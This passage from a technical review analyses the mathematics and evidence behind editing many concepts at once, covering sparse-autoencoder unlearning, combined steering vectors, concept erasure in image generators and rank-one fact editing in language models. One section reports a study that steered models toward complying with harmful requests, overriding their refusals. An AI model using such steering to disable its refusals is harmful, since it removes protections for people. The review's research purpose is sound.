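Chen and colleagues did measure the effect on other facts when they used latents to choose which weights to delete. They taught Gemma 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, then zeroed weights at the positions where the relevant latents' decoder vectors were largest. The table gives their approximate results for this method and for deleting the weights of whole neurons.

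| After deletion | Guided by latents | Guided by neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on the private question | 80% | 65% |
| Fails on a reworded version | 70% | 25% |
| Answers unrelated questions correctly | 70% | 20% |

The latent-guided method was much more selective. A 70% score on unrelated questions is still poor if the model could answer nearly all of them beforehand, but less worrying if it could not.

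In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried to make small Gemma models fail questions on hazardous biology by editing their activations. Setting the relevant latents to zero was ineffective, so they had to force the latents to negative values wherever they were active. Editing one latent at a time could remove some of the answers with little effect outside biology. Editing several together removed more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing method that fine-tunes the weights. Setting a latent to a negative value removes its contribution and also pushes the activations in the opposite direction, and each extra latent adds another push.

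SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, includes one in which the tester ablates varying numbers of latents associated with one class of text, then checks that a classifier for that class gets worse while classifiers for the other classes do not. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies this test to Gemma 3 4B with three datasets and three random seeds. It compares an SAE with a catalogue of 422,645 concepts that the paper's method finds in the activation's raw dimensions without any training. Removing a concept cleanly with the catalogue required removing several units together. With enough units removed, the catalogue was as selective as the SAE, and with the largest number tested it was more selective, so a comparison at a single number could rank either method higher.

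### Clamping a growing share of a dictionary

Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, went as far as overwriting every latent. Using EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity from 3,036 people, they studied three models that had already learned to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones. They trained SAEs on every layer and looked for latents related to abnormality, age, sex and medication.

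To change a concept, they ranked the latents by how closely their decoder directions aligned with a linear classifier for it. They then clamped the top fraction $f$ of the dictionary to its average values in the target group, for example people with normal recordings. Two frozen linear classifiers measured the result, one for the target concept and one for a concept that should survive. With $A(f)$ for a classifier's score (0.5 for guessing), selectivity is

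$$\Delta=\int_0^1\big(A_{\text{other}}(f)-A_{\text{target}}(f)\big)\,df.$$

As a control, the researchers subtracted the average $\Delta$ for latents clamped in random order. At $f=1$, every recording has the same latent values and hence the same activation, so both classifiers perform at chance. The score thus measures how much sooner the target disappears than the other concept.

The best result came from SleepFM, a model with 128-dimensional activations and a dictionary of 1,024 latents for its second layer. After the researchers clamped 164 of these latents, the frequency spectrum decoded from an abnormal adult recording fell entirely within the normal range. Projecting out 164 directions would probably have deleted the whole 128-dimensional activation, so this edit depended on changing latent values and leaving the other latents in place.

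Elsewhere, clamping was no more selective than clamping in random order, which Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues call a "wrecking ball" outcome. In the fourth layer of a model called LaBraM, clamping degraded age and abnormality together. In a third model, REVE, classifiers could detect abnormality well in the layers the team examined in detail, but clamping could not selectively remove it from them.

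Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues describe age and pathology as concepts that cannot be suppressed without corrupting each other. Their results support that claim only for particular models and layers, because both concepts could be edited selectively in the second and third layers of SleepFM. All three models were given recordings from the same people, so the association between age and illness in the data cannot fully explain the problem. The method of choosing latents may also contribute, since a classifier's direction is a readout vector and can differ from the direction of the feature it reads.

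Clamping hundreds of latents to their average values also makes the activation less sparse, which zeroing does not. The averages are usually small but not zero, so clamping switches on many latents that were inactive. Random latents may also change the activation less than the chosen ones do, which would make them too weak a control.

### Adding several steering vectors

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) combined vectors for three behaviours: answering in another language, answering briefly, and complying with harmful requests. Each vector was the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts, scaled to length one. The researchers tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths, then added two or three together in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

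They injected each vector at a layer that suited it, which in Llama 3.1 8B was layer 6 for the language vector and layer 14 for the other two. The score was the harmonic mean of success on each behaviour and a rating of the answer's relevance and coherence, so failure on any one sharply lowered the score. For comparison, they requested the same behaviours in the prompt.

Together, the language and compliance vectors beat the prompt on average in all four models. The language and brevity vectors generally did worse than the prompt, and their results varied more across languages. All three vectors together beat the prompt in every model, but their results varied the most.

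The vectors for different behaviours were nearly perpendicular at every depth, except that the language and brevity vectors overlapped slightly in late layers. Kang and colleagues conjecture that low cosine similarity predicts which vectors will combine well.

Their comparison with prompting is poor evidence for this. Models often refused when the prompt told them to comply with a harmful request, so prompting was easy to beat in any combination that included compliance. The vectors did worse than prompting only when combining language with brevity, which was the only combination without compliance. The overlap also appeared in late layers, whereas the researchers added the vectors in early and middle ones. The wider variation between languages is better evidence, because refusals do not explain it.

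The ratings were also fairly lenient about damage. One showcased success is a German answer to a question about how vaccination works and what herd immunity is. Translated, it amounts to saying that vaccines protect against infection, and that no infection means no illness and no pain.

Kang and colleagues review other attempts at plain addition, which have had mixed results. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) summed several vectors into one and injected it at a single layer, and the behaviours mostly interfered destructively. Stolfo and colleagues (2025) succeeded in combining two instructions by giving each vector its own layer, though only in a small test on one model. Cao and colleagues (2024) had partial success with two vectors at a single layer after optimising each vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Separate layers may help, but the studies also differ in their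 concepts, models and vectors.

Other methods use training to combine behaviours. Duy Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) learn a gate that decides how strongly each vector acts on each token, and penalise overlap between the vectors. Han and colleagues (2024) learn a matrix for each behaviour and apply the sum of the matrices to the model's final activation. Radevski and colleagues (2026) train special input tokens instead of editing activations, including some tokens dedicated to combining behaviours. All of these methods require training for each behaviour. The gates in the first method reduce unnecessary edits as well as conflict between vectors, so a good result would not show that perpendicular vectors were responsible.

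### Overlap or contaminated vectors

Random directions in a crowded space overlap too little to explain failures with two or three vectors. By the earlier formula for steering $r$ features, adding two random unit vectors at Llama's width of 4,096 shifts the readout of an unrelated feature by about 2% of each vector's strength. Serious interference with so few vectors requires related directions, very strong steering, or vectors that contain something other than the intended concept.

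A steering vector is an estimate, and it can pick up any property that differs between the two sets of prompts. Suppose two vectors are meant to add the perpendicular features $w_1$ and $w_2$, but both also contain an unwanted feature $u$:

$$s_1=w_1+\tfrac12u,\qquad s_2=w_2+\tfrac12u.$$

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.2, although their intended features do not overlap. Adding both vectors adds a full unit of $u$, the same amount as each intended feature. With $q$ such vectors, the amount of $u$ grows in proportion to $q$, whereas independent errors would grow like $\sqrt q$.

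Making the vectors perpendicular doesn't solve this problem. Subtracting from $s_2$ its projection onto $s_1$ gives

$$s_2'=w_2-\tfrac15w_1+\tfrac25u.$$

The new vector is perpendicular to $s_1$, but it keeps most of the contamination and now also pushes against the first concept.

A correlation between cosine similarity and failure therefore does not show whether the features overlap or the vectors are contaminated. Kang and colleagues found that language and brevity vectors overlapped more for languages that need more tokens to express the same text. They suggest that the overlap may partly reflect text length, which would make it contamination. Their language vectors also had cosine similarities of 0.6 to 1.0 with one another in early layers. Each vector contrasts a language with English, so they all share a push away from English. Adding the German and French vectors would apply that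 push twice.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied the quality of single vectors, which they built for 38 datasets in six models. They computed a signal-to-noise ratio that compares the distance between the two groups of activations with the spread within each group. This ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly a vector moved the model's choices on multiple-choice questions. The correlation was 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

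Bhattarai and Alhanai then generated artificial activations from known, overlapping directions. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the estimated vector matched the true direction, −0.33 with the number of other active features, and −0.01 with the dictionary's coherence. They conclude that steering succeeds when the estimated vector matches the true feature direction, and that overlap across the whole dictionary matters little.

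Much of the 0.91 follows from the set-up. Suppose the two groups differ by $\Delta$ in the target feature, each group has $n$ examples, and each example has $k$ other active features with variance $\sigma^2$ and nearly perpendicular directions. If the spread in the target feature itself is small, then with $R=\Delta^2/(2k\sigma^2)$,

$$\text{signal-to-noise}\approx R+\frac1n,\qquad \text{alignment}^2\approx\frac{nR}{1+nR}.$$

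Both rise with $R$, so they must rise together, and neither depends on coherence. More examples would remove this kind of error, because the artificial noise was independent of the group, but would not remove contamination by a property that consistently accompanies the target, such as text length. The results on real models indicate that clean vectors matter, but they concern one vector at a time.

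### Excessive strength

A combination can also fail because one of its vectors is harmful on its own. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors that make a model mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They applied one vector at a time while the model solved arithmetic word problems. The usual kind of vector acts on every token, while a second version acts on only four tokens of the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one of their two training objectives, averaged over 50 concepts.

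| Model | No steering | Concept requested in the prompt | Vector on every token | Vector on four prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79.0 | 61.0 | 10.7 | 50.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93.0 | 88.6 | 8.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.0 | 93.4 | 6.6 | 78.2 |

Applying a single vector to every token removed nearly all of the model's ability to solve the problems. This happened without a second concept to interfere, so a study of several vectors needs the damage each one does alone as a baseline. The prompt results show that mentioning an irrelevant concept also makes arithmetic harder, but this accounts for only a small part of the loss.

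In the two Gemma models, the four-token vector also steered less effectively on these problems, so some of its advantage may come from weaker steering. In Qwen, it steered more effectively and did less damage. Weakening the every-token vector to 80% or 50% of its strength did not resolve the trade-off between accuracy on benchmarks and resistance to prompts that discourage the concept, so the number of tokens edited matters as well as the strength.

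Adding vectors at the same layer increases the total push. If $q$ unit vectors have pairwise cosine similarity $c$ and each has strength $\alpha$, their sum has length

$$\alpha\sqrt{q+q(q-1)c}.$$

Adding two perpendicular vectors, each of length $\alpha$, shifts the activation by $1.41\alpha$. A cosine similarity of 0.2 between them increases the shift by about 10%, to $1.55\alpha$. Adding the second vector at full strength enlarges the edit much more than moderate overlap does. Researchers could separate the two effects by holding the total length fixed and varying only the angle between the vectors.

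### The cylindrical hypothesis

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that better vectors cannot make steering fully predictable, because the uncertainty comes from the geometry of overlapping concepts. They write the difference $v_d$ between an activation that expresses the desired concept and the original activation as a sum of contributions from many concepts. Each contribution has a part along $v_d$ and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular parts sum to zero.

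A steering vector estimated from many prompts will not match $v_d$ exactly on any particular input. Gao and colleagues describe the mismatch by its direction in a plane perpendicular to $v_d$. A mismatch in some sectors of this plane helps the concept appear, while a mismatch in others delays or suppresses it. The line along $v_d$ and the plane around it describe a cylinder, which gives the hypothesis its name. Every input has its own cylinder, and Gao and colleagues argue that $v_d$ and the steering vector do not determine where its helpful sectors lie.

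They tested the idea on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. For a given concept, they checked whether inputs with more similar $v_d$ vectors also had more similar steering strengths at which the concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. When they shrank the perpendicular part of the steering vector in another experiment, the concept appeared only at higher strengths, and the output stayed coherent for longer.

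The cancellation at the centre of the theory is true of any sum of vectors and therefore provides no evidence about language models. The definition of a helpful sector is also ambiguous. Let $p_1,\dots,p_n$ be the concepts' contributions within the plane, and write the mismatch as

$$\beta_1p_1+\beta_2p_2+\dots+\beta_np_n.$$

Gao and colleagues call the sector helpful if the target's coefficient exceeds the sum of all the others. But the contributions $p_i$ sum to zero, so adding the same number $t$ to every coefficient leaves the mismatch unchanged. It changes the target's coefficient by $t$ and the sum of the others by $(n-1)t$. With three or more concepts, a suitable $t$ can therefore put the same mismatch in either kind of sector, unless something besides the geometry fixes the coefficients.

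The experiments are also inconclusive. Shrinking the perpendicular part shortens the whole vector, so a weaker edit could produce the same results. A correlation near zero is consistent with the hypothesis, but noisy measurements of when a concept first appears could also produce it.

The claim that the uncertainty is unavoidable relies on having more concepts than dimensions, since many combinations of concepts then give the same $v_d$. The claim is correct if every combination is possible. But if only a few features differ between the two activations, sparse decoding can often identify them, as it can identify the active features in one activation. Gao and colleagues show convincingly that steering one concept works very differently on different inputs. They do not rule out an editor that could predict the difference, and they did not test several vectors together.

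### From activations to behaviour

Damage at one layer harms the model's behaviour only if later layers use what the edit changed. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates latents that mainly respond to the input from those that mainly affect the output. An edit could badly distort a latent of the first kind with little effect on the model's output.

Random disturbances to an activation also tend to have little effect on the output because the activation has many dimensions. For small edits, a change $\delta$ in the activation alters the model's preference for one answer over another by about $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of that preference. If $\delta$ points in a random direction, the size of this product is typically $\lVert g\rVert\lVert\delta\rVert/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the activation's width. In Gemma 2 2B, a random disturbance therefore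 has about 1/48 of the effect of an equally large one along $g$. The answer changes only if the shift is big enough to reverse the preference. Activation plateaus, which appeared in six language models in the rotation experiments, further reduce the effect of small disturbances.

This protection weakens when an edit acts on every token of a long answer. If each token has a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the solution, a 200-token solution fails 87% of the time. That may be one reason Bao and colleagues' vectors lowered scores by 68 to 90 points on arithmetic but only 12 to 35 on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Guessing also gets about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, which limits how far a score can fall.

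The EEG study measured damage with linear classifiers at the edited layer, so the damage it found may overstate or understate the effect on the models' final predictions. SHIFT measured a classifier's actual decisions, but only on one task. A test of many simultaneous edits would need both kinds of measurement and a control edit of the same size.

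## Removing many concepts from image generators

Researchers have removed dozens, hundreds and recently thousands of concepts from a single image generator, far more than steering studies have combined. Developers want such edits so that a model cannot draw a particular celebrity, a copyrighted character or a nude body. Many methods change the layers through which the prompt influences the image. Those layers begin with a linear map, so the earlier algebra applies almost unchanged.

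### How a prompt reaches the image

A text-to-image model first converts each token of the prompt into a vector, its embedding $c$. Embeddings have 768 entries in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model in most of these experiments. A second network starts from random noise and removes it over several dozen steps until an image remains. At every step, cross-attention layers bring in the prompt. Each position in the image has a query vector $g$ of length $m$, and receives a weighted average of contributions from the tokens:

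$$\sum_j \alpha_j W_V c_j,\qquad \alpha_j\propto \exp\!\big(g\cdot W_K c_j/\sqrt m\big).$$

The matrix $W_K$ determines how much a position draws on each token, and $W_V$ determines what the token contributes.

Closed-form editing computes new versions of these matrices from a formula, without any training. An engineer who wants to remove churches picks a harmless substitute, such as "factory", and looks for a matrix that treats "church" as the old matrix $W_0$ treated "factory". Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a method from 2024, turns this into a least-squares problem. Let $T$ be the set of targets, with embeddings $c_i$ and substitutes $c_i^*$, and let $P$ be a list of concepts to preserve. In the form that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, give, the problem is

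$$\min_W\ \sum_{i\in T}\lVert Wc_i-W_0c_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W_0c_j\rVert^2,$$

and its solution is

$$W=\Big(\sum_{i\in T}W_0c_i^*c_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}W_0c_jc_j^\top\Big)N^{-1},\qquad N=\sum_{i\in T}c_ic_i^\top+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^\top.$$

With a single target $c$, the edit simplifies to $W-W_0=W_0(c^*-c)\,c^\top N^{-1}$. The intended change to the target's output is $W_0(c^*-c)$. The actual change is a fraction $\ell=c^\top N^{-1}c$ of that amount, where $\ell$ is the target's leverage among the listed embeddings. The output for a preserved embedding $p$, which should stay the same, changes by a fraction $c^\top N^{-1}p$ of the same amount. The squares of these unwanted fractions sum to $\ell(1-\ell)$ over the preserved set. At a leverage of ½, the target's output moves only halfway to its substitute's, and the squared unwanted changes add up to a quarter of the squared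 intended change.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that UCE can harm preserved concepts whose embeddings are correlated with the target's. That needs a qualification. The inverse of $N$ exists only if the listed embeddings span all 768 dimensions. If there are fewer of them and they are linearly independent, an exact solution exists however much they overlap. Overlap matters again once the engineer adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2$ to keep the edit small. For one target and one preserved embedding, both of length one and with inner product $\rho$, the preserved output then changes by a fraction

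$$\frac{\lambda\rho}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}$$

of the intended change. With $\lambda=0.1$, this is 0.8% at an overlap of 0.1 and 22.5% at an overlap of 0.9.

Long lists of concepts cause conflict even without a penalty, because the concepts' leverages sum to at most 768. With 100 targets and 1,000 preserved concepts, the average leverage is at most 0.70.

Zhang and colleagues' own method forbids any change to the preserved outputs. If $c_\perp$ is the part of the target perpendicular to every preserved embedding, the update is

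$$W-W_0=\frac{W_0(c^*-c)\,c_\perp^\top}{\lVert c_\perp\rVert^2}.$$

The update moves the target all the way to its substitute and leaves the listed concepts unchanged. An update can do this for $q$ targets with freely chosen substitutes and $r$ preserved concepts, all with independent embeddings, only if $q+r$ is at most 768, the same limit as for a fixed linear eraser. If $c_\perp$ is short, the update is large and can disturb unlisted concepts.

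Even listed concepts changed slightly in Stable Diffusion. The text encoder mixes information between tokens and adds their positions, so the embedding of "church" in a full sentence differs from the one in the formula. When Zhang and colleagues removed one of ten object classes at a time, a classifier's accuracy on the removed class fell to 0.8% on average, compared with 7.8% for UCE. Accuracy on the other nine classes fell by 2.4 points, compared with 6.7 for UCE. In the newer model FLUX, they edited the embedding layer, before any mixing, and accuracy on the other classes fell by 0.6 points, compared with 2.2 for UCE.

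### From one concept to thousands

UCE can edit many concepts at once, but *ACE* (2025) reports that it sometimes leaves traces of them when the list is long. Mass Concept Erasure (MACE, 2024) erased 100 concepts by combining a closed-form edit with a small trained module for each concept. *SPEED* (Li et al., 2026) removed 100 concepts in five seconds with an update that, like Zhang and colleagues', leaves a chosen set of concepts unchanged. In *Forget Many, Forget Right*, Deng et al. (2026) report a closed-form method that can remove up to five times as many concepts as the best competing method before image quality becomes unacceptable. They consider earlier multi-concept methods inadequate at large scale, especially for concrete objects.

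Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the largest count in *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, and say that earlier methods could handle only a few hundred concepts. A single linear map cannot send thousands of embeddings in 768 dimensions to freely chosen substitutes, so any method that succeeds at this scale must use structure that the concepts share, or edit different prompts differently. Seo and colleagues first fit a low-rank statistical model to the concepts, which uses their shared structure.

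*Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how the drawbacks of erasure grow as the number of concepts removed at once rises from 10 to 64. Its method, SuPLoRA, groups related targets under a general concept, such as "bird" for macaws and bald eagles, and trains one module per group. Each module adds $AB$ to a weight matrix. The researchers choose $B$ so that it gives zero on the main directions for "bird", then freeze it and train only $A$, so the module has little effect on the general concept.

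To check for damage, they left 100 other objects and 100 other celebrities unerased and generated eight images of each. Before any edit, classifiers recognised 97% of the object images and 87% of the celebrity images. The last column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between images generated from 10,000 ordinary captions and real photographs. FID is lower when the statistics of the two sets are more alike.

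| Concepts removed | Method | Removed objects still recognised | Kept objects recognised | Kept celebrities recognised | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 objects | MACE | 5.0% | 92.9% | 83.9% | 18.37 |
| | SuPLoRA | 0.0% | 93.4% | 84.6% | 17.95 |
| 20 objects | MACE | 7.2% | 79.9% | 81.0% | 18.75 |
| | SuPLoRA | 3.1% | 82.5% | 83.3% | 18.09 |
| 10 objects, 10 celebrities | MACE | 8.8% | 81.3% | 81.6% | 18.51 |
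| | SuPLoRA | 0.0% | 87.0% | 81.6% | 18.04 |
| 20 objects, 20 celebrities | MACE | 5.3% | 59.1% | 76.6% | 18.05 |
| | SuPLoRA | 1.9% | 73.9% | 82.0% | 17.61 |
| 30 objects, 30 celebrities, 4 kinds of nudity | UCE | 7.8% | 47.9% | 73.6% | 18.51 |
| | MACE | 9.2% | 50.6% | 78.5% | 18.36 |
| | SuPLoRA | 4.2% | 65.0% | 83.4% | 17.92 |

Removal worked about equally well for every number of concepts tested, but recognition of the kept objects dropped from 93% to 51% under MACE. FID hardly changed, and was slightly better after 40 removals than after 10. It didn't reflect the damage because Tu and colleagues had picked the captions least related to any of the removed concepts. Removal rates and FID alone would have shown almost no harm from removing more concepts.

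SuPLoRA preserved more than MACE, but its geometry explains only part of the advantage. In a separate comparison, 56.5% of the other objects stayed recognisable with ordinary modules, 59.9% with a random frozen $B$, and 61.5% with the specially chosen $B$. Freezing $B$ leaves fewer parameters to train, which accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

### Cartoon characters and interacting targets

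Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, edit the value vectors $v=W_Vc$ while the model runs. An earlier method, AdaVD, records the target's value vector $t$ and removes the part of $v$ that lies along it:

$$v'=v-\delta\,\frac{t\cdot v}{t\cdot t}\,t.$$

The gate $\delta$ is close to zero unless $v$ and $t$ point in similar directions, so the edit mostly leaves unrelated prompts alone. But the vector for Snoopy probably also contains whatever cartoon characters have in common. The new method, CARE, therefore replaces $t$ with

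$$u=\Big(\tfrac1M B^\top B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t,$$

where the rows of $B$ are the value vectors of $M$ concepts to keep, called anchors. A small $\gamma$ reduces the parts of $t$ that the anchors share, and a very large one gives AdaVD again.

Upman and colleagues tried both methods on one, two and three cartoon characters. The table shows CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt, so a low score for a target means successful removal. The last column averages the FID between edited and unedited images of Pikachu, a dog and a legislator, which the researchers wanted to preserve.

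| Targets | Method | Snoopy | Mickey | SpongeBob | FID of the bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 28.49 | 26.50 | 27.30 | |
| Snoopy | AdaVD | 20.28 | 26.53 | 27.25 | 4.73 |
| | CARE | 19.42 | 23.92 | 22.74 | 4.00 |
| Snoopy, Mickey | AdaVD | 20.29 | 19.93 | 27.27 | 4.89 |
| | CARE | 19.45 | 22.55 | 27.24 | 4.17 |
| All three | AdaVD | 19.39 | 19.73 | 20.34 | 5.63 |
| | CARE | 19.45 | 22.56 | 18.40 | 4.88 |

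CARE changed the non-target concepts less than AdaVD did, but it erased Mickey less thoroughly (Mickey's score was 22.55 with CARE and 19.93 with AdaVD). Upman and colleagues describe Mickey as harder to erase when there are several targets. But they never erased Mickey alone, so the experiment cannot show that erasing Snoopy made Mickey harder to erase. Adding SpongeBob as a third target left Mickey's score unchanged, which suggests that the number of targets was not the problem.

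The anchors are a more likely cause. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $u$ approaches the part of $t$ perpendicular to the anchors. The edit leaves the rest of $t$ in place, so a target that has much in common with the anchors survives. The same thing happened with celebrities. Bruce Lee's score was 17.2 with anchors chosen without reference to him and 22.9 with closely related ones. The method removed him at $\gamma=0.2$ (17.2) but hardly did so at $\gamma=0.1$ (30.0), so removal can fail abruptly as $\gamma$ is lowered to protect the anchors.

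The table's results for removing only Snoopy with CARE are hard to explain. Mickey's CLIP score fell by 2.6 points and SpongeBob's by 4.6, although their FIDs were lower than under AdaVD. SpongeBob's score returned to normal when CARE removed Mickey as well. Either these characters changed in a way that FID did not detect, or some of the CLIP scores are wrong.

Damage to untargeted concepts grew by only about a fifth when the number of targets rose from one to three. A gated edit should behave this way, because a prompt about a legislator resembles none of the three targets and should keep every gate nearly closed.

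### Close relatives or everything equally

UCE's removals differ widely in how much they harm other concepts. If the embeddings formed a tight frame, every removal should do about the same harm on average. In the ten-class test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, removing the English springer lowered accuracy on the other classes by 0.0 points, removing the church lowered it by 15.1 and removing the cassette player lowered it by 20.8. The cassette player is a special case because UCE's software edits only the last token of a name, here "player", but editing both tokens still lowered accuracy by 16.2 points.

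Removing a concept often damages related concepts most. When MACE removed Snoopy, the FID was 118 for Mickey, 112 for SpongeBob, 82 for Pikachu, 66 for the legislator and 43 for the dog. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study, AGE, which found that removing a concept mainly affects a small neighbourhood of related ones. Because the effects are uneven, Li et al. preserve only the most affected concepts, which leaves more room for edits than trying to preserve everything.

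Removing many specific concepts can also damage a general one. As Tu and colleagues removed more celebrities from Stable Diffusion, it became worse at drawing people of any kind. This would happen if each celebrity's embedding contained a "person" component, because the edits' effects on that shared component would add up, as contamination does when steering vectors are summed.

But closeness can't explain all the damage in Tu and colleagues' table. After removing ten objects, MACE lost another 13.0 points on the kept objects when it removed ten more objects, and 11.6 points when it removed ten celebrities instead. With 800 test images, that difference is within sampling error. Celebrities have little to do with accordions or teapots, so much of this damage must depend on how many concepts MACE removed, not which ones. MACE's trained modules could be responsible, because merging them changes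 the weights for every prompt. The similar loss in both cases is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings form a tight frame. The loss is also larger than projection alone would suggest, since removing 40 of 768 dimensions reduces the squared length of an average direction by only about 5%.

Erasing a concept does not always harm closely related ones. After removing the cassette player from FLUX, Zhang and colleagues tested seven other classes. Accuracy on loudspeakers, the most closely related class, rose by two or three points, while accuracy on volleyballs fell by 13 points with UCE. Loudspeakers may have been in the preserved set, which would have protected them.

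### Sparse autoencoders as editors and as detectors

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to edit an image only where a concept is present. An image generator has a separate activation for each patch of the image, so a latent for horses should be active only on patches that contain part of a horse. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, found that the latents locate objects well but that using them to edit often ruins the picture.

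Cassano and colleagues tested methods that multiply a latent by a negative number or subtract a large multiple of its direction. Weaker edits, such as setting the latent to zero, leave the object visible. Farrell, Lau and Conmy had to force latents negative in language models for the same reason. Cassano and colleagues compared the edited activations with normal ones, then used a vision-language model to look for artifacts such as grey blobs in the images.

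| Autoencoder | Activation values outside the normal range | Artifacts when latents steer | Artifacts when latents only detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SAE for SDXL Turbo | 83.7% | 61.0% | 8.0% |

Only 1–2% of unedited images had artifacts. The edited activations were also too long, falling outside the normal range of lengths in about half of cases with SAeUron and in all cases with the SDXL Turbo autoencoder.

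The last column shows the repair. Cassano and colleagues use the latents to find patches that contain the object, then overwrite those patches with activations from elsewhere in the same image, so the model itself produced every activation in the result. Human judges confirmed the improvement on a smaller set of images, finding artifacts in 91% of SAEmnesia's images before the repair and 10% after.

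The repair left removal about as effective for three of the autoencoders and improved it from 78% to 94% for G-SAE. The SDXL Turbo version removed its target only 14% of the time with or without the repair, so its low artifact rate is not much of a success. With SAeUron, a classifier recognised the correct artistic style in 87% of images after the repair, up from 74%, but recognised other objects slightly less often (81%, down from 86%).

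The steering and repaired versions use the same latents, so overlap between latents cannot by itself explain why steering did more damage. Much of the extra damage came from how far steering pushed the latents. Pushing several latents negative on the same patch would probably make this worse, although Cassano and colleagues removed only one object at a time. Their repair is limited instead by the area of the image, because it has to copy from patches that contain none of the targets. If it finds no such patches, it fills the image with random noise.

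### What the images leave open

A method can score perfectly on removing concepts even if it ruins the generator. In Tu and colleagues' comparison, a method called Forget-Me-Not had a perfect removal score, but the generator's images no longer contained any recognisable object or celebrity, and its FID rose to 408. Removal rates are therefore informative only alongside a test of the concepts meant to be kept, preferably ones closely related to those removed.

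Even a clean result reveals little about directions inside the model. Editing $W_K$ and $W_V$ changes what the network does with the embedding of "church", but the text encoder still produces that embedding, and the layers that draw steeples keep their weights. A count of 64 removed concepts may therefore mean that 64 names no longer produce the matching images, as with the autoencoders that stopped outputting a feature they still represented. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) audited six erasure methods and found that a concept's absence from the images does not establish its removal from the model.

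When an edit makes images of kept concepts worse, the cause is equally unclear. It could be overlapping embeddings, merged training modules or activations outside their normal range. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure the kept concepts' embeddings and activations, as well as the images, before and after the edit.

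## Rewriting many facts in a language model's weights

Language models learn many facts in training, and some are wrong or go out of date. Retraining is expensive, so researchers have worked out formulas for overwriting individual facts in the weights. In 2025, one group wrote two million facts into a single model this way, far more than the number of concepts anyone has removed from an image generator.

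### A layer as a table of keys and values

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, or MLP. The block turns the activation into a longer vector $k$, multiplies it by a matrix $W$, and adds the result, $v=Wk$, back to the activation. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats $W$ as a table in which the key $k$ identifies a subject and the value $v$ encodes facts about that subject. For the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is French", ROME reads the key at the last token of "Darrieux". It then searches for a value $v_e$ that makes the model output a different language.

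Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, give the derivation. Let the columns of $K$ be the existing keys and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME looks for a new matrix that disturbs the old pairs as little as possible while storing the new pair exactly:

$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat WK-V\rVert^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \hat Wk_e=v_e.$$

Assume that training has already made $W$ the best least-squares fit, so that $WC=VK^\top$ with $C=KK^\top$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $\hat WC=VK^\top+\Lambda k_e^\top$ for some vector $\Lambda$. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves $(\hat W-W)C=\Lambda k_e^\top$, and the constraint fixes $\Lambda$. The result is

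$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_e-Wk_e)\,k_e^\top C^{-1}}{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_e}.$$

The added matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name.

### What one edit does to another fact

Multiplying the new matrix by some other key $k_j$ shows the side effect. The value for that key shifts by

$$p(k_e,k_j)\,(v_e-Wk_e),\qquad p(k_e,k_j)=\frac{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_e}.$$

So every other fact receives a multiple $p$ of the change meant for the edited one. The coefficient is an inner product of the two keys after whitening by $C^{-1/2}$, divided by the squared length of the edited key. After $n$ edits, with $\delta_i$ the change that edit $i$ makes to its own value, the total shift in an original fact is

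$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(k_{e_i},k_j)\,\delta_i.$$

For an edited fact, the sum includes only later edits, because the fact's own edit corrected for the earlier ones. The oldest edits are therefore subject to the most interference.

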